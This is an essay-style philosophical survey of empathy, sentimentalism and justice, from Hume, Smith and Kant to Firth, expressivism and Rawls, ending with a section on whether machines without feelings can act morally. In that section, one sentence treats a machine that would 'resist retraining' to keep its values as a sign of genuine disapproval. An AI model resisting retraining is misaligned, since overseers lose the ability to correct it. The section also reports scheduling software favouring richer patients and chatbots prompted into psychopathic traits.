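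Someone who wants to ground morality in empathy must also explain how people arrived at the principle of equal concern. Smith's remark about the European and the Chinese earthquake suggests that sympathy alone would not have led them to it. Perhaps people sometimes empathise first and draw the principle from what they learn. A man who gets to know one homeless person may discover that homeless people's lives matter more than he had thought. In 1997 Batson and colleagues reported three experiments suggesting that empathy for one member of a stigmatised group can improve people's attitudes to the whole group. This also counts against Prinz's claim that attention to individuals rarely leads to concern for many. But a kinder attitude towards a group falls well short of the belief the sicker children needed others to hold, that all members of a group count equally.

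Reflection may also reduce sympathy without redirecting it. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that teaching people about the preference for named victims led them to give less to a named victim and no more to unnamed ones. This result is uncertain because Maier's team could not reproduce the preference itself.

As an alternative, Prinz suggests that people concentrate on types of action, such as theft or torture, instead of thinking about victims, and teach their children to be outraged by these actions wherever they happen. Someone who hates genocide itself doesn't have to feel anything for particular foreigners. Prinz adds that anger and guilt may be biased mainly because people let empathy guide these emotions.

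Persson and Savulescu reply that parents can also teach children to be outraged by people who work on Sundays. Explaining why torture deserves outrage and Sunday work doesn't requires mentioning what torture does to its victims. They add that people feel little indignation about harm to those they have never cared about, and that outrage has no target when suffering comes from a flood or a congenital illness. Prinz could rely on concern instead of outrage in cases like floods, and could pick out the right types of action by measuring harm, as he recommends elsewhere. The need for some account of harm shows that outrage can't replace empathy unless something else has already settled whose suffering counts, but it doesn't show that people must feel that harm themselves.

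### Choosing not to feel

The psychologist C. Daryl Cameron studies why empathy declines when there are many victims. The John Templeton Foundation's *Is empathy a renewable resource*, which describes one of his projects, explains that imagining so much suffering can make empathy seem too demanding. People may then see the sufferers as alien, or even as not fully human.

On this view, a person who reads about a famine and feels nothing may have avoided empathy. Empathy is unpleasant when others are suffering, it may cost money, and it makes competing with them harder. People who want to avoid it can change the channel, look away from the faces, or tell themselves that the victims are used to hardship. People also have reasons to seek empathy out, since it can bring friendship and a good reputation.

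If people feel less for large groups because they suppress their empathy, the effect should appear mainly in those who are good at controlling their emotions. An experiment with 237 participants found this pattern. Those who were skilled at regulating their emotions reported less concern for several children than for one, but the difference disappeared when participants took the children's perspective. Prinz compared empathy to a bicycle that cannot cross an ocean, but these results suggest that some people could have felt more empathy and preferred not to.

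That would be a good reply to the claim that the bias is intrinsic, but it doesn't tell anyone how to choose. A wish for a good reputation will make a man empathise with whomever his friends admire. If he chooses instead to read about a famine that his friends ignore, it is probably because he already thinks the victims matter as much as anyone. He is then choosing by the principle of impartiality, though his feelings as he reads may still be what makes him send money. The exercises that Tagesson and colleagues tried failed, which suggests that choosing to feel more may also be harder than choosing to feel less.

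### Training compassion

Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, who study emotion and the brain, distinguish sharing another person's distress from feeling compassion for them, a distinction Bloom relies on. Klimecki, Singer and colleagues tested it in 2014 by training people first to share others' suffering and then to cultivate benevolence and friendliness. After each course, participants lay in a brain scanner and watched videos, some of everyday scenes and some of people suffering.

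Peterson reports that empathy training made participants share more of the suffering and feel worse. After compassion training, they reported more positive feelings, and a different brain network was active. This supports Peterson's view that people can change how they respond to suffering. It also gives Bloom a practical argument, since nurses who share every patient's pain may wear themselves out or start avoiding the ward, but can carry on if they feel warmly towards patients instead.

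Persson and Savulescu agree that too much empathy can paralyse people, but they quote a Buddhist scholar whom Bloom also cites. The scholar says that meditation lets people move quickly from feeling another's distress to acting compassionately. If so, the trained nurse still feels some distress at first but has learned not to stay in it. The 2014 study can't settle this, because everyone received the empathy training first and nobody had to help anyone.

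The study also didn't test fairness. A person who has learned to feel warmly towards people in videos could still move Sheri up the list, as people who felt warm and compassionate did in Batson's experiment. Many traditional compassion exercises try to address partiality. The meditator wishes happiness first to himself or a friend, then to a stranger, then to someone he dislikes, and finally to all beings. His feeling spreads to new people, and he may come to care about the stranger for the stranger's own sake. But he didn't work out the sequence by following his feelings, and whoever designed it already thought that enemies deserve compassion too.

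### Exceptionally generous people

Some people make great sacrifices to help distant strangers, and researchers can ask whether they empathise more or less than others. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists (who try to give where their money will do most good) and 176 members of the general public. On average, the effective altruists reported giving away about 16% of their income, the organ donors about 10% and the general public about 4%.

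The organ donors had more empathic concern than the general public and fewer psychopathic traits. The effective altruists did better on tests of reasoning, but were no more empathic than the public and were worse at recognising emotions in written statements. Yet when participants divided money between more and less effective charities over 16 rounds, both groups chose the effective ones more often than the public did. The organ donors did so even though they reported caring less about effectiveness than the public did.

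Within each of the three groups, people who scored higher on empathy had more impartial attitudes about whom to help, after the researchers controlled for differences in reasoning. Among the organ donors and the effective altruists, people who scored higher on empathy gave more to effective charities, as did people who scored higher on reasoning. These results are evidence against the view that empathy inevitably makes people parochial.

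Bloom could fairly reply that the empathy score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits, none of which is the same as feeling what another person feels. He could claim the organ donors as examples of compassion. The study also can't show that empathy made anyone impartial, because the donors may have believed that strangers count equally before they felt anything for a particular stranger. The effective altruists show that people can be very generous to strangers without unusual empathy, but not that they could be so generous with no empathy at all.

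### What would decide between correcting empathy and replacing it

An experiment could separate the effects of feeling and principle. Researchers might randomly assign people to one of three courses, each lasting several months. One group would practise imagining the lives of many kinds of stranger, with teachers who never mentioned that everyone counts equally. Another would study arguments for impartiality, learn to compare how much good different charities do, and practise setting their feelings aside. The third would do both. Six months later, all the participants would face choices like the one about Sheri. These would involve kinds of people the courses had not covered, and the participants' own time or money would be at stake.

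If the people who had only practised imagining strangers became fairer to the children lower on the list, empathy could correct itself, and sentimentalists like Kauppinen would have good evidence for their account. If only the people who had studied impartiality became fairer, the correction would come from a principle. In that case, if those who had also practised empathy gave up more of their own time and money than those who had studied impartiality alone, Persson and Savulescu would be right that people should reform empathy rather than remove it. If they gave up no more, people could replace empathy with the principle.

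The researchers would need to measure shared distress and concern separately throughout. People who had set their distress aside might still help only as much as they cared about the children. They would then have replaced affective empathy with another feeling, not with reason.

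## Whether sentiment can account for justice and obligation

Correcting empathy's biases can help only people who have some empathy. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who used to enjoy making others happy, but whose own grief has left him unmoved by anyone else's troubles. He still has the means to help people in distress, so he drags himself out of his "deadly insensibility" and helps them because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help now has real moral worth for the first time.

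This seems harsh on people who enjoy being kind. Kant compares their kindness to a love of honour, which deserves encouragement, but not esteem, when it happens to serve the common good. One can reject that comparison and still accept that the man had a duty to help all along, whatever he felt, and this is the point that troubles sentimentalists. Kant argues that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity. In his view, the command not to lie applies to every rational being, human or not, so it cannot rest on anything peculiar to human nature, such as sympathy. He adds that people can be commanded to help but not to feel love.

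Kant gave feelings a role in morality. *Active Sympathetic Participation* (2009) explains that in later work he made it a duty to take an active part in the fate of others and to use natural compassion as a means to this. He did not make it a duty simply to feel sad or glad with them. He also held that people obey the moral law out of respect, a feeling that reason itself produces.

Hume can explain the grieving man fairly easily. He says that someone who notices he lacks a good motive "may hate himself upon that account" and do the right thing from a sense of duty. The grieving man may disapprove of his own coldness, and that disapproval can move him to act. But suppose another man is cold by nature and doesn't mind being so. Hume can call him vicious because other people disapprove of him, but it is less clear why their disapproval should give him a duty.

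### A moral sense that approves of itself

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks Hume had an answer. Hume compared himself to an anatomist, who explains why people approve of virtue, and contrasted this with a painter, who makes virtue attractive. Neither task seems to justify morality, but in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures, Korsgaard finds a justification in combining them. If people learn where their moral feelings come from and are still glad to have them, they have no reason to resist those feelings. She calls this reflective endorsement.

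In the *Treatise*, Hume tests a faculty by whether people still trust it after using it to judge itself. Reason does badly because, he argues, the longer people reason about whether reasoning is reliable, the less confidence they have in it. The moral sense does well, since someone who learns that moral approval comes from sympathy will approve of sympathy too, and so trust the feeling more.

In the *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether virtue is also good for the person who has it. Traits that are useful or agreeable to their owner obviously are, and people who are agreeable to others get liked. For benevolence, he borrows an argument from the English bishop Joseph Butler that nobody can be happy without desires to satisfy, and that satisfying kind desires is as gratifying as satisfying any others, with the advantage that kind desires are pleasant to have.

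A critic might ask whether morality is good from a standpoint outside both morality and self-interest. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume follows Hutcheson in denying that there is such a standpoint. On this view, people can call a thing good or bad only from a standpoint they occupy, and morality is judged good from each standpoint that human nature supplies.

The moral sense's approval of itself, like the self-approval of Smith's spectator, does little on its own to justify it. A man who admires revenge may also admire the sense of family honour that makes him admire it. Self-interest might correct him if a feud is killing his sons, but it wouldn't correct a code that benefits everyone who follows it at the expense of outsiders. Such a code might pass both of Hume's tests, self-approval and self-interest.

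The naturally cold man raises a different problem, because he has no moral sense that could approve of itself. He may see that kind people are happier and wish he had been born kinder, but that gives him no reason to help the person in front of him today. Korsgaard points out that, on Hume's theory, people come to share others' dislike of them through sympathy, and can hate themselves merely from imagining what others would think. But this too depends on sympathy. Hume can therefore say that the man is vicious and that others are right to blame him by a standard they have good reason to keep, but Hume can't show that the man himself has a reason to change. Marshall thinks the man fails to perceive something real, but has much the same difficulty in making him care.

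Kant seems to be right about what people mean by duty, since they still blame someone after learning that he feels nothing. But describing a duty that doesn't depend on feeling does not show that it exists. Kant can show that only if reason can produce respect for the moral law even in someone who starts with no concern for others, and Hume denied that reason could do this.

### Whose feelings a judgement reports

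If people blame the cold man whatever he feels, sentimentalists have to explain what the blame means. Suppose Ann says that J.'s neighbour acted wrongly, and Ben says that he didn't. On the simplest view, Ann means that she disapproves of what the neighbour did, and Ben means that he doesn't. Then both are telling the truth, and they disagree no more than if Ann had said she was cold and Ben had said he was warm. The view also makes it too hard to be morally mistaken. A slave-owner who said that slavery was right would be mistaken only if he didn't in fact approve of it, which he could check by examining his own feelings.

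Gilbert Harman suggests that people who argue about right and wrong assume they share standards and argue about what those standards imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people also disagree with those they aren't talking to. Another proposal is that Ann and Ben disagree because their desires conflict. If Ann wants people to shun the neighbour and Ben wants them to leave him alone, they can't both get their way. But the supporters of two football teams can't both get their way either, and neither side has to think the other is mistaken.

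Ann and Ben do disagree if both are talking about the same observer. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He worked out the observer's features by asking what makes people discount a moral verdict, such as the judge's ignorance of the facts or stake in the matter. His observer therefore knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. If Ann thinks any such observer would react against the neighbour, and Ben thinks some would not, one of them is wrong.

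Firth left open whether the ideal observer's reaction is a feeling. His requirement that the observer be dispassionate is awkward for a sentimentalist who thinks the reaction is a feeling. Smith's spectator, for example, resents injuries. To keep that resentment while excluding jealousy and anger at a rival, the sentimentalist needs to know which passions are moral.

### Why an ideal observer's verdict should move anyone

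Solving the problem of disagreement this way makes motivation harder to explain. Ann's own disapproval would make her cooler towards the neighbour, but a belief about an imaginary person's disapproval might not. Richard Joyce compares such a belief to the belief that drunken Vikings would mock an action, which a sensible person could hold without being moved by it.

The theory has to explain why an ideal observer is a better guide than an arbitrary one. Michael Smith, a contemporary rationalist, argues that people are more coherent if they want to do what they believe a fully rational and informed version of themselves would advise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a follower of Adam Smith could say the same about the impartial spectator's wishes. This works if people already accept the spectator's authority. A cold man doesn't, so he can note what the spectator would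 want and do something else without being incoherent.

Kauppinen suggests, more boldly, that people may govern themselves, rather than follow whatever desire they happen to have, only when an imagined spectator guides them. The spectator would then bind anyone who acts autonomously, much as Kant thought reason does. But a patient swindler who resists every distraction seems to govern himself very well. He may need to step back from his desires, but it is hard to see why he would have to view them impartially.

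Critics also say that Firth could choose the observer's features only by relying on prior moral judgements. Describing the observer as kind and fair would assume a standard of kindness and fairness that doesn't come from the observer. If the description is neutral, someone well informed, consistent and impartial might still approve of something monstrous, such as ethnic cleansing. Even "impartial" is not clearly neutral, since a defender of caste might say that a good judge gives each caste's pain its proper weight.

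Firth could answer that he has only described how people decide moral questions. David Enoch replies that this way of deciding makes sense because people think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's reactions. People want a clear-eyed witness to a car crash because the crash happened independently of the witness. If the observer's reactions *made* acts wrong, it is unclear why better-informed reactions should count for more.

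Hume can reply without assuming such facts. If people correct their feelings to avoid contradicting one another, as he thought, then the ideal observer should have whatever features best prevent such conflicts. This explains without circularity why the observer must be informed and impartial. It gives less support to Firth's belief that all ideal observers would agree, since two people with different temperaments may still differ after correcting their feelings. Where ideal observers disagree, as Richard Brandt pointed out, the theory implies that there is no fact of the matter.

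### Judgements as attitudes

Expressivists try to avoid both problems by denying that moral judgements report anyone's feelings. Someone who says "the sun is shining" expresses a belief without saying that they have it. In the same way, Ann expresses disapproval of the neighbour without saying that she or anybody else disapproves. Her disagreement with Ben is a conflict between their attitudes, and her judgement can move her to act because it is itself a motivating state.

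The early expressivist A. J. Ayer spoke of a special ethical feeling. But no feeling seems to be common to all moral judgements, so later expressivists identify moral attitudes by their role in a person's thought and conduct. On Simon Blackburn's account, a man who disapproves of polluting rivers is reluctant to pollute them, applauds others who share his reluctance, dislikes those who lack it, and would rather not lose it himself. A man who hates celery usually has no such attitudes towards people who enjoy it. Moral opponents also differ in this way from rival football supporters, who don't normally think that everyone ought to support their team.

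Allan Gibbard's version needs even less feeling. He holds that thinking stealing is wrong means thinking it rational for thieves to feel guilty and for others to resent them, unless they have some excuse. Thinking a feeling rational means accepting norms that permit it, and accepting a norm means being ready to act and feel as it directs and to stand by it in discussion. A listener too tired to be angry with J.'s neighbour can still judge him, because she accepts norms that permit anger at people like him.

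Expressivists can also agree with Kant that the cold man has a duty. When Ann says that he ought to help whether or not he feels anything, she expresses an attitude towards what he does, and she need not make an exception for people without sympathy. This is a good account of what she means, but it gives the cold man no reason of his own to help. Expressivists may doubt that a moral judgement has to give him one.

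Expressivists have more trouble with logic. A man who sees nothing wrong with stealing can still say, "If stealing is wrong, then paying a boy to steal is wrong," so he isn't expressing disapproval of stealing. Yet anyone who accepts his sentence and also thinks that stealing is wrong has to conclude that paying a boy to steal is wrong. Expressivists must explain how this inference works if the word "wrong" gets its meaning from disapproval.

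Gibbard later proposed that moral judgements are plans for what to do and feel in various situations, including imaginary ones. Plans can be inconsistent, as beliefs can, and someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion has no consistent plan to follow. This helps with the problem, but it makes moral judgement look even less like a feeling. Kauppinen judged in 2012 that no solution had won wide agreement.

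### Feelings that fit

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson make the standard part of the judgement. To think something shameful is to think that shame is a *fitting* response to it. A person can think this without feeling ashamed. If wrongness works in the same way, Ann thinks that resentment fits what the neighbour did and Ben thinks that it doesn't, so they really disagree. Ann's judgement is also naturally connected to her feelings, since people make such judgements to guide what they feel.

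D'Arms and Jacobson hold that an emotion is fitting if its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that the envious person lacks, so it may fit when a colleague gets the promotion someone else wanted, even if feeling it would be nasty or unwise. An emotion can also be unfitting when there is good reason to feel it. If a demon threatens to kill everyone who doesn't admire him, people have an excellent reason to admire him even though he isn't admirable.

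It is harder to say what resentment presents. If it presents someone as having acted wrongly, then explaining wrong acts as those that resentment fits is circular. John McDowell accepts a circle of this kind. He thinks that people can't explain what is funny without mentioning amusement, or identify amusement without mentioning what is funny, but can still learn something by tracing the connection. People would then correct their moral judgements one at a time, using the others. People usually do this, though it won't help anyone whose judgements are all bad.

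If we can describe what resentment presents without mentioning resentment, the account is no longer circular, but the feeling may become unimportant. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement fits in terms that don't depend on human responses. Fear looks like a weak example of this, since it seems to fit whatever threatens serious harm, and we can describe such threats without mentioning fear. Amusement is a better example, because funny things seem to have little in common except that they amuse people.

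Berker also asks why D'Arms and Jacobson restrict their theory to what they call the sentimentalist values. The restriction matters here because resentment may be more like fear than amusement. Kauppinen says resentment responds to disregard. If so, one could say that the neighbour acted wrongly because he disregarded J., and treat resentment as a way of noticing the disregard. A sentimentalist would have to add that disregard matters only because people resent it, which is hard to believe in the victim's case.

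Smith had already complained that philosophers who equated virtue with suitable feelings gave no measure of suitability. His own measure, the impartial spectator, again makes suitability depend on feeling, but it also reopens the question of how the spectator's features were chosen.

### How people invented honesty

Debts are a problem for any theory that derives duty from kind feelings. Suppose a hard-working man has borrowed money from someone who would waste the repayment on drink. Sympathy with both of them might favour letting him keep the money, yet he ought to pay it back.

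Hume held that an action gets its merit from the motive behind it, but he could find no natural motive that gives merit to repaying a loan. Repaying is often against the borrower's interest, and kindness to the lender isn't a reason if the lender is a "profligate debauchee" whom the money will harm. An honest borrower repays because it would be wrong not to. But that motive can't be what first gave repayment its merit, because failing to repay would be wrong only if repayment already had merit. Hume concluded that people had to invent the rules of property before honesty could be a virtue.

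Hume thinks people came to respect property because they are generous mainly to their family and friends, and because the things they want are scarce and easy to carry off. Each person sees that he would do better if everyone left other people's possessions alone, and shows that he is willing to do so if others are. They don't need to promise anything, just as two men rowing a boat fall into time with each other without having agreed to. Taking a neighbour's corn became theft only once there was such a rule. Those who break the rule find that others stop cooperating with them.

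Promises need a further convention. Hume argues that nobody can create a duty just by willing it, because a duty depends on what observers would disapprove of, which an act of will can't change. People who exchange only what they have in front of them miss many opportunities. Two farmers whose corn ripens on different days would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but whoever gets help first may not return it. So people adopt a set phrase for promising, and whoever uses it accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails to do what he promised.

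At first, the rules of justice rest on self-interest. As a society grows, people stop noticing that their own small thefts weaken it, but they still feel for the victims of other people's thefts. This sympathy makes them disapprove of injustice, and by habit they extend the disapproval to themselves. Parents and politicians encourage this disapproval. So sympathy makes it a virtue to keep the rules of justice, although it doesn't produce them.

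The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars disagree about whether this solves Hume's original problem. Some think honest people act from redirected greed, but greed doesn't always lead to honesty, and Hume says nobody approves of greed as a motive. Stephen Darwall suggests the motive is a disposition to treat the rules themselves as reasons. Rachel Cohon thinks Hume makes an exception for the invented virtues and allows the sense of duty to be their motive. Cohon's reading fits the honest borrower best, since he repays only because he thinks he must.

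### The sensible knave and the missing will

Since the benefits come from the whole system of rules, a single breach may do no harm. Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever he can profit without weakening the system. Hume admits it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man. If his heart doesn't rebel at the thought of villainy, he has lost "a considerable motive to virtue". Honest people value their peace of mind and their satisfaction with their past conduct more than what the knave gains.

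The knave may say that he doesn't value them, but Korsgaard defends Hume by appealing again to the contagion of feeling. Unless the knave is very hardened, he will know how others would see him if they found out what he had done, and he will feel some of their contempt even if he considers it unreasonable. Hume's reply therefore doesn't depend only on the pleasure that honest people take in honesty.

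But Korsgaard thinks this is the wrong kind of answer, and she explains why with another example. A lawyer's client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could destroy it and nobody would know. She has read Hume, so she knows that she disapproves of injustice because injustice *generally* does damage. This injustice would do none, and the research would do a great deal of good. Her disapproval now seems to her a mistake. It may still make her too miserable to destroy the will, but she would cure herself of the feeling if she could.

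The lawyer has become a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much happiness they produce. Korsgaard notes that this also happened to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that he felt as if scales had fallen from his eyes when he read Hume. But Korsgaard doesn't think the lawyer can stop there. If the lawyer may ask whether her disapproval is really a reason, she may ask the same about her wish to be useful. Korsgaard concludes, as Kant did, that people must test each motive as it arises by asking whether they could will everyone to act on it. Kant's example is a man who makes a false promise to get out of difficulty. If everyone in difficulty did that, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't will his policy as a law for all.

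Kant's test explains why the knave acts wrongly even when he does no damage: he relies on other people to keep a rule that he breaks. Smith can explain it too, by having the lawyer imagine being the nephew, cheated of money his uncle left him, or the dead man, whose will she is burning. Either would resent her, and an impartial spectator would share the resentment even if nobody ever discovered the fraud and the legal system survived it. The nephew has a claim only because people have conventions about wills, but given those conventions, she wrongs *him*. This is a better answer than Hume's, and it needs no principle that the lawyer could outgrow by learning where it came from. It won't persuade a knave who doesn't care what the nephew or the spectator would feel, just as Kant's test won't persuade one who doesn't care whether he could will his policy for everyone.

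### Three farmers and a spectator

If sympathy approves of justice because of its benefits, it might also approve of sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. John Rawls made this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He describes a spectator, like Hume's and Smith's, who imagines being each affected person in turn. The pains he shares offset some of the pleasures, and he approves in proportion to the balance. Suppose three farmers have to share a river, and we use numbers to measure how well each would live under two schemes.

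| | Ada | Bruno | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Scheme 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The spectator prefers the first scheme. This might be sensible if the columns were three years in one person's life, because someone who put up with the bad year would also enjoy the two good ones. But Carl never enjoys what Ada and Bruno gain. Rawls argues that the spectator, by fusing their feelings into his own, treats three people as if they were one and so fails to take seriously that they are separate.

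Hume can partly escape this, because his common point of view is mostly for judging characters, not for adding up the benefits of every scheme. But he explains people's approval of justice by their sympathy with the public interest, and he says little about how the public should divide the benefits.

Smith seems to have a stronger reply, because his spectator enters into each person's resentment separately. Carl can complain that the first scheme gives him 5 less than the second, while Ada and Bruno can each complain that the second gives them 4 less than the first. Carl's complaint is the strongest, so a spectator who compares the complaints one by one will prefer the second scheme.

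However, a spectator who enters into each complaint separately can still add them up afterwards. Rawls's spectator also considers each person in turn. Together, Ada's and Bruno's complaints come to 8 against Carl's 5, so the first scheme wins again. Smith would need a reason not to add, and a simple ban on adding also has drawbacks. If a thousand farmers stood to lose 4 each so that Carl could avoid losing 5, many people would think that the thousand should prevail.

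Smith has another reason to side with Carl, which is that resentment depends on more than the size of a loss. He says no impartial spectator can go along with someone who takes what is useful to a neighbour merely because it would be at least as useful to himself. So if Ada and Bruno divert water that Carl already has as his share, the spectator will share his resentment and not their disappointment at having to give it back, even though they would gain more than he loses. This answers Rawls in cases where one person injures another for his own advantage. It is less clear what the spectator would feel about an official who diverted the water for Ada and Bruno's sake and gained nothing himself.

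The answer also assumes that Carl already had a share. If the three have only just arrived at the river, nobody has taken anything, and Smith's spectator has no injury to resent. Smith thought that people can often fulfil the rules of justice by sitting still and doing nothing, but the farmers can't share the river that way. Rawls thought that someone who loves several people with conflicting interests cannot tell from love alone what to do. His solution was to ask which principles they would choose if none of them knew which person he would be. Each would then have to consider ending up as Carl, and Rawls expected them to choose principles that favour the second scheme. A sympathetic person has a motive to ask this on behalf of all three, but her sympathy with each does not tell her how to divide the water.

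## Whether a machine without feelings can judge or act morally

Suppose Ada, Bruno and Carl stop arguing about the river and let a computer program decide. The program predicts how each farmer would feel under either scheme and recommends the second. When Bruno objects, it explains that nobody should be left with almost nothing so that two others can have more. The program has no feelings. The farmers may be content with its advice, but it is unclear whether it judged the first scheme unfair or only predicted what people would say about it.

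Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use examples to explain the philosopher James Moor's distinctions between kinds of ethical machine. A cash machine that dispenses the right amount has an ethical safeguard built in but no representation of honesty. An "explicit ethical agent" represents ethical considerations and acts on them. A "full ethical agent" also has consciousness and free will. Formosa and Ryan think engineers could already build a simple explicit ethical agent, such as a self-driving car that, when it can't avoid a crash, steers towards the smaller group of pedestrians because that maximises happiness. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that any explicit ethical agent would have to be a full one. In her view, anything that can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them must be able to feel.

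### Why a machine might need to feel

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human but without experiences. Suppose a zombie is stepping on a woman's foot, and it stops when she tells it that this hurts and asks it to stop. Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for stopping, because it has never felt pain. To act for a moral reason, she argues, one has to value something, and "entities that do not feel cannot value". An algorithm's values would only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She calls her view Humean because Hume held that beliefs do not move anyone to act without a passion.

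Véliz also thinks an unfeeling machine would have to follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, and then have to keep adding exceptions, such as one for vaccinating children. This objection is stronger against hand-written rules than against language models, which learn from examples and can usually tell a vaccination from an assault. Véliz's argument therefore now depends mainly on her claim about valuing.

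Her greatest worry is that people will blame machines and excuse their makers. Locking up a robot would not punish it, since it doesn't value its freedom. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible for their products, but it doesn't show that the products can't make moral judgements. A haulage firm, for example, may have to pay for a crash even though its driver is a moral agent.

*The heart of an AI* applies Hume and Smith to machines and compares moral sense to a pigeon's sense of direction. A researcher who has watched pigeons for years can predict their routes, but she can't sense the Earth's magnetic field, so she couldn't navigate as they do. In the same way, a machine might predict what a good person would do without having a moral sense. But the researcher could use a compass, which responds to the same field without feeling anything, so the comparison doesn't show that navigating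 requires feeling.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argue that engineers have created a safety problem by giving machines cognitive empathy and a show of concern but no affect, which promotes sociopathic behaviour. Human sociopaths also learn what other people feel and what to say to them, and may harm them anyway. Crable adds in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths at least fear for themselves, while a machine has nothing to fear. Her examples include a surgery-scheduling program that begins to favour patients whose insurance pays more. Since nobody can foresee every such decision, Christov-Moore's group wants machines to be vulnerable. Damasio says that an empathic machine must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

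The comparison with sociopaths leaves out that sociopaths want things for themselves. A pocket calculator feels nothing for anyone and is harmless. The scheduling program is dangerous because it pursues a goal that leaves out how ill people are, and empathy is only one possible check on such a goal. Crable also describes Roshni Lulla's finding that chatbots needed only a little prompting to take on psychopathic or narcissistic traits. The prompting presumably didn't reduce the chatbots' feelings, so a lack of feeling can't by itself explain the change.

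The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn also compares machine empathy with psychopathy in *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* (The Conversation), but allows that morality may not strictly require empathy. In a more academic essay, *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) holds that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense, though not in the full sense that people are.

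### Doing the same job without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no consciousness, and argues that nothing in the idea of moral agency rules this out. The robot would need desires to act. Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Her want counts as a desire because, together with her belief about where the markers are, it leads her to get one, whether or not it feels like anything. If a desire is whatever does this job, a robot can have desires, including a desire that other people be well off. Semler suggests it might even have more desires about other people than about itself, because satisfying its selfish desires would give it no pleasure.

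This weakens Véliz's appeal to Hume. Hume's argument shows at most that a moral agent needs passions, and he thought people know their calm passions more by their effects than by the feeling itself. He did think calm passions feel like something, but his argument about motivation depends little on that feeling.

The robot would also have to understand what is wrong with hurting people. Semler thinks it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It wouldn't know what pain feels like, but people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what an octopus feels. She describes a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason to excuse it just because it can't share the victim's pain.

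Véliz could reply that people recognise an octopus's suffering as bad because they have suffered themselves. Semler admits that her everyday examples involve conscious people and that her claim about unconscious agents is partly speculative. Like Marshall's cold sociopath, the robot might know that hurting people is wrong without any contact with what makes it wrong. Véliz is right that the robot would be missing something important, but this doesn't seem to stop it from making the judgement.

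Expressivists have good reason to agree, because they identify moral attitudes by what those attitudes do. A machine that disapproved of polluting rivers would refuse to help with it, object when others did it, criticise people who didn't mind, and resist retraining that would remove its disapproval. This description doesn't mention experience. A spam filter blocks messages but does none of the rest, so it doesn't disapprove of spam. Disapproval is a matter of degree, and depends on how many of these things a machine does and how reliably it does them.

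Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that moral agents need beliefs and intentions but not consciousness, and that having the right functional states is enough to have beliefs and intentions. One argument is that people ascribe moral agency competently without knowing which non-human beings are conscious. This argument isn't decisive, since people might be assuming that the agents they blame are conscious. Gudmunsen also argues that machines are usually not responsible for what they do, because people designed them and they lack autonomy. Giving machines feelings would not remove this objection, since designers could choose the feelings too.

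### Rules, and whether feeling gets in the way

Rationalists can leave feeling out altogether. Formosa and Ryan describe programmers who code a moral theory directly, train a system on many human judgements, or combine the two. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Semler cites, has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't become frightened or frustrated.

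Soldiers have killed civilians out of fear or in revenge for a dead friend, but they have also refused to fire on a crowd because the order horrified them. A machine that can't feel horror will fire if its rules permit it. Véliz makes a similar point when she says that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after considering what it has done. Machines without feelings are therefore safer only when they have good rules and interpret them well.

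Smith would add that people wrote the rules of war because they were horrified by what armies did, so a robot that follows those rules relies on sentiments it has never had. A rationalist would say that the people who wrote them were responding to reasons, which the robot can follow too. A robot's good behavior would be consistent with both views, so it wouldn't settle the dispute.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises a different objection through the case of Adam, whose father is in a coma. Doctors can probably keep the father alive for another decade with a reduced quality of life, or they can let him die and use his organs to save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its recommendation and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is shallow, though it would be sensible to use an app to calculate the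 interest on a mortgage. Anyone could do that calculation for Adam, but he has to make the decision about his father himself. Sparrow also thinks the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. An aunt who once had to make the same decision about her husband might help Adam in a way the app cannot.

But Adam would be just as shallow if he obeyed his aunt without thinking. So the example shows that he can't hand over his responsibility to anybody, not that the app can't judge what he should do.

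### Verdicts at second hand

Whether the farmers' program can judge the first scheme unfair depends on what a moral judgement is. If Prinz is right that it is an emotion such as anger or guilt, the program can only report what others would judge. Slote would add that the program doesn't fully understand its own report. But on one reading of Hume, and on Firth's ideal observer theory, a moral judgement is a belief about how a suitable spectator would react. The program might form such beliefs more reliably than most people.

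The program can't approve of a stranger's grief the way Smith's busy passer-by does, because it would feel nothing however long it considered the stranger. It can know only that people would share his grief.

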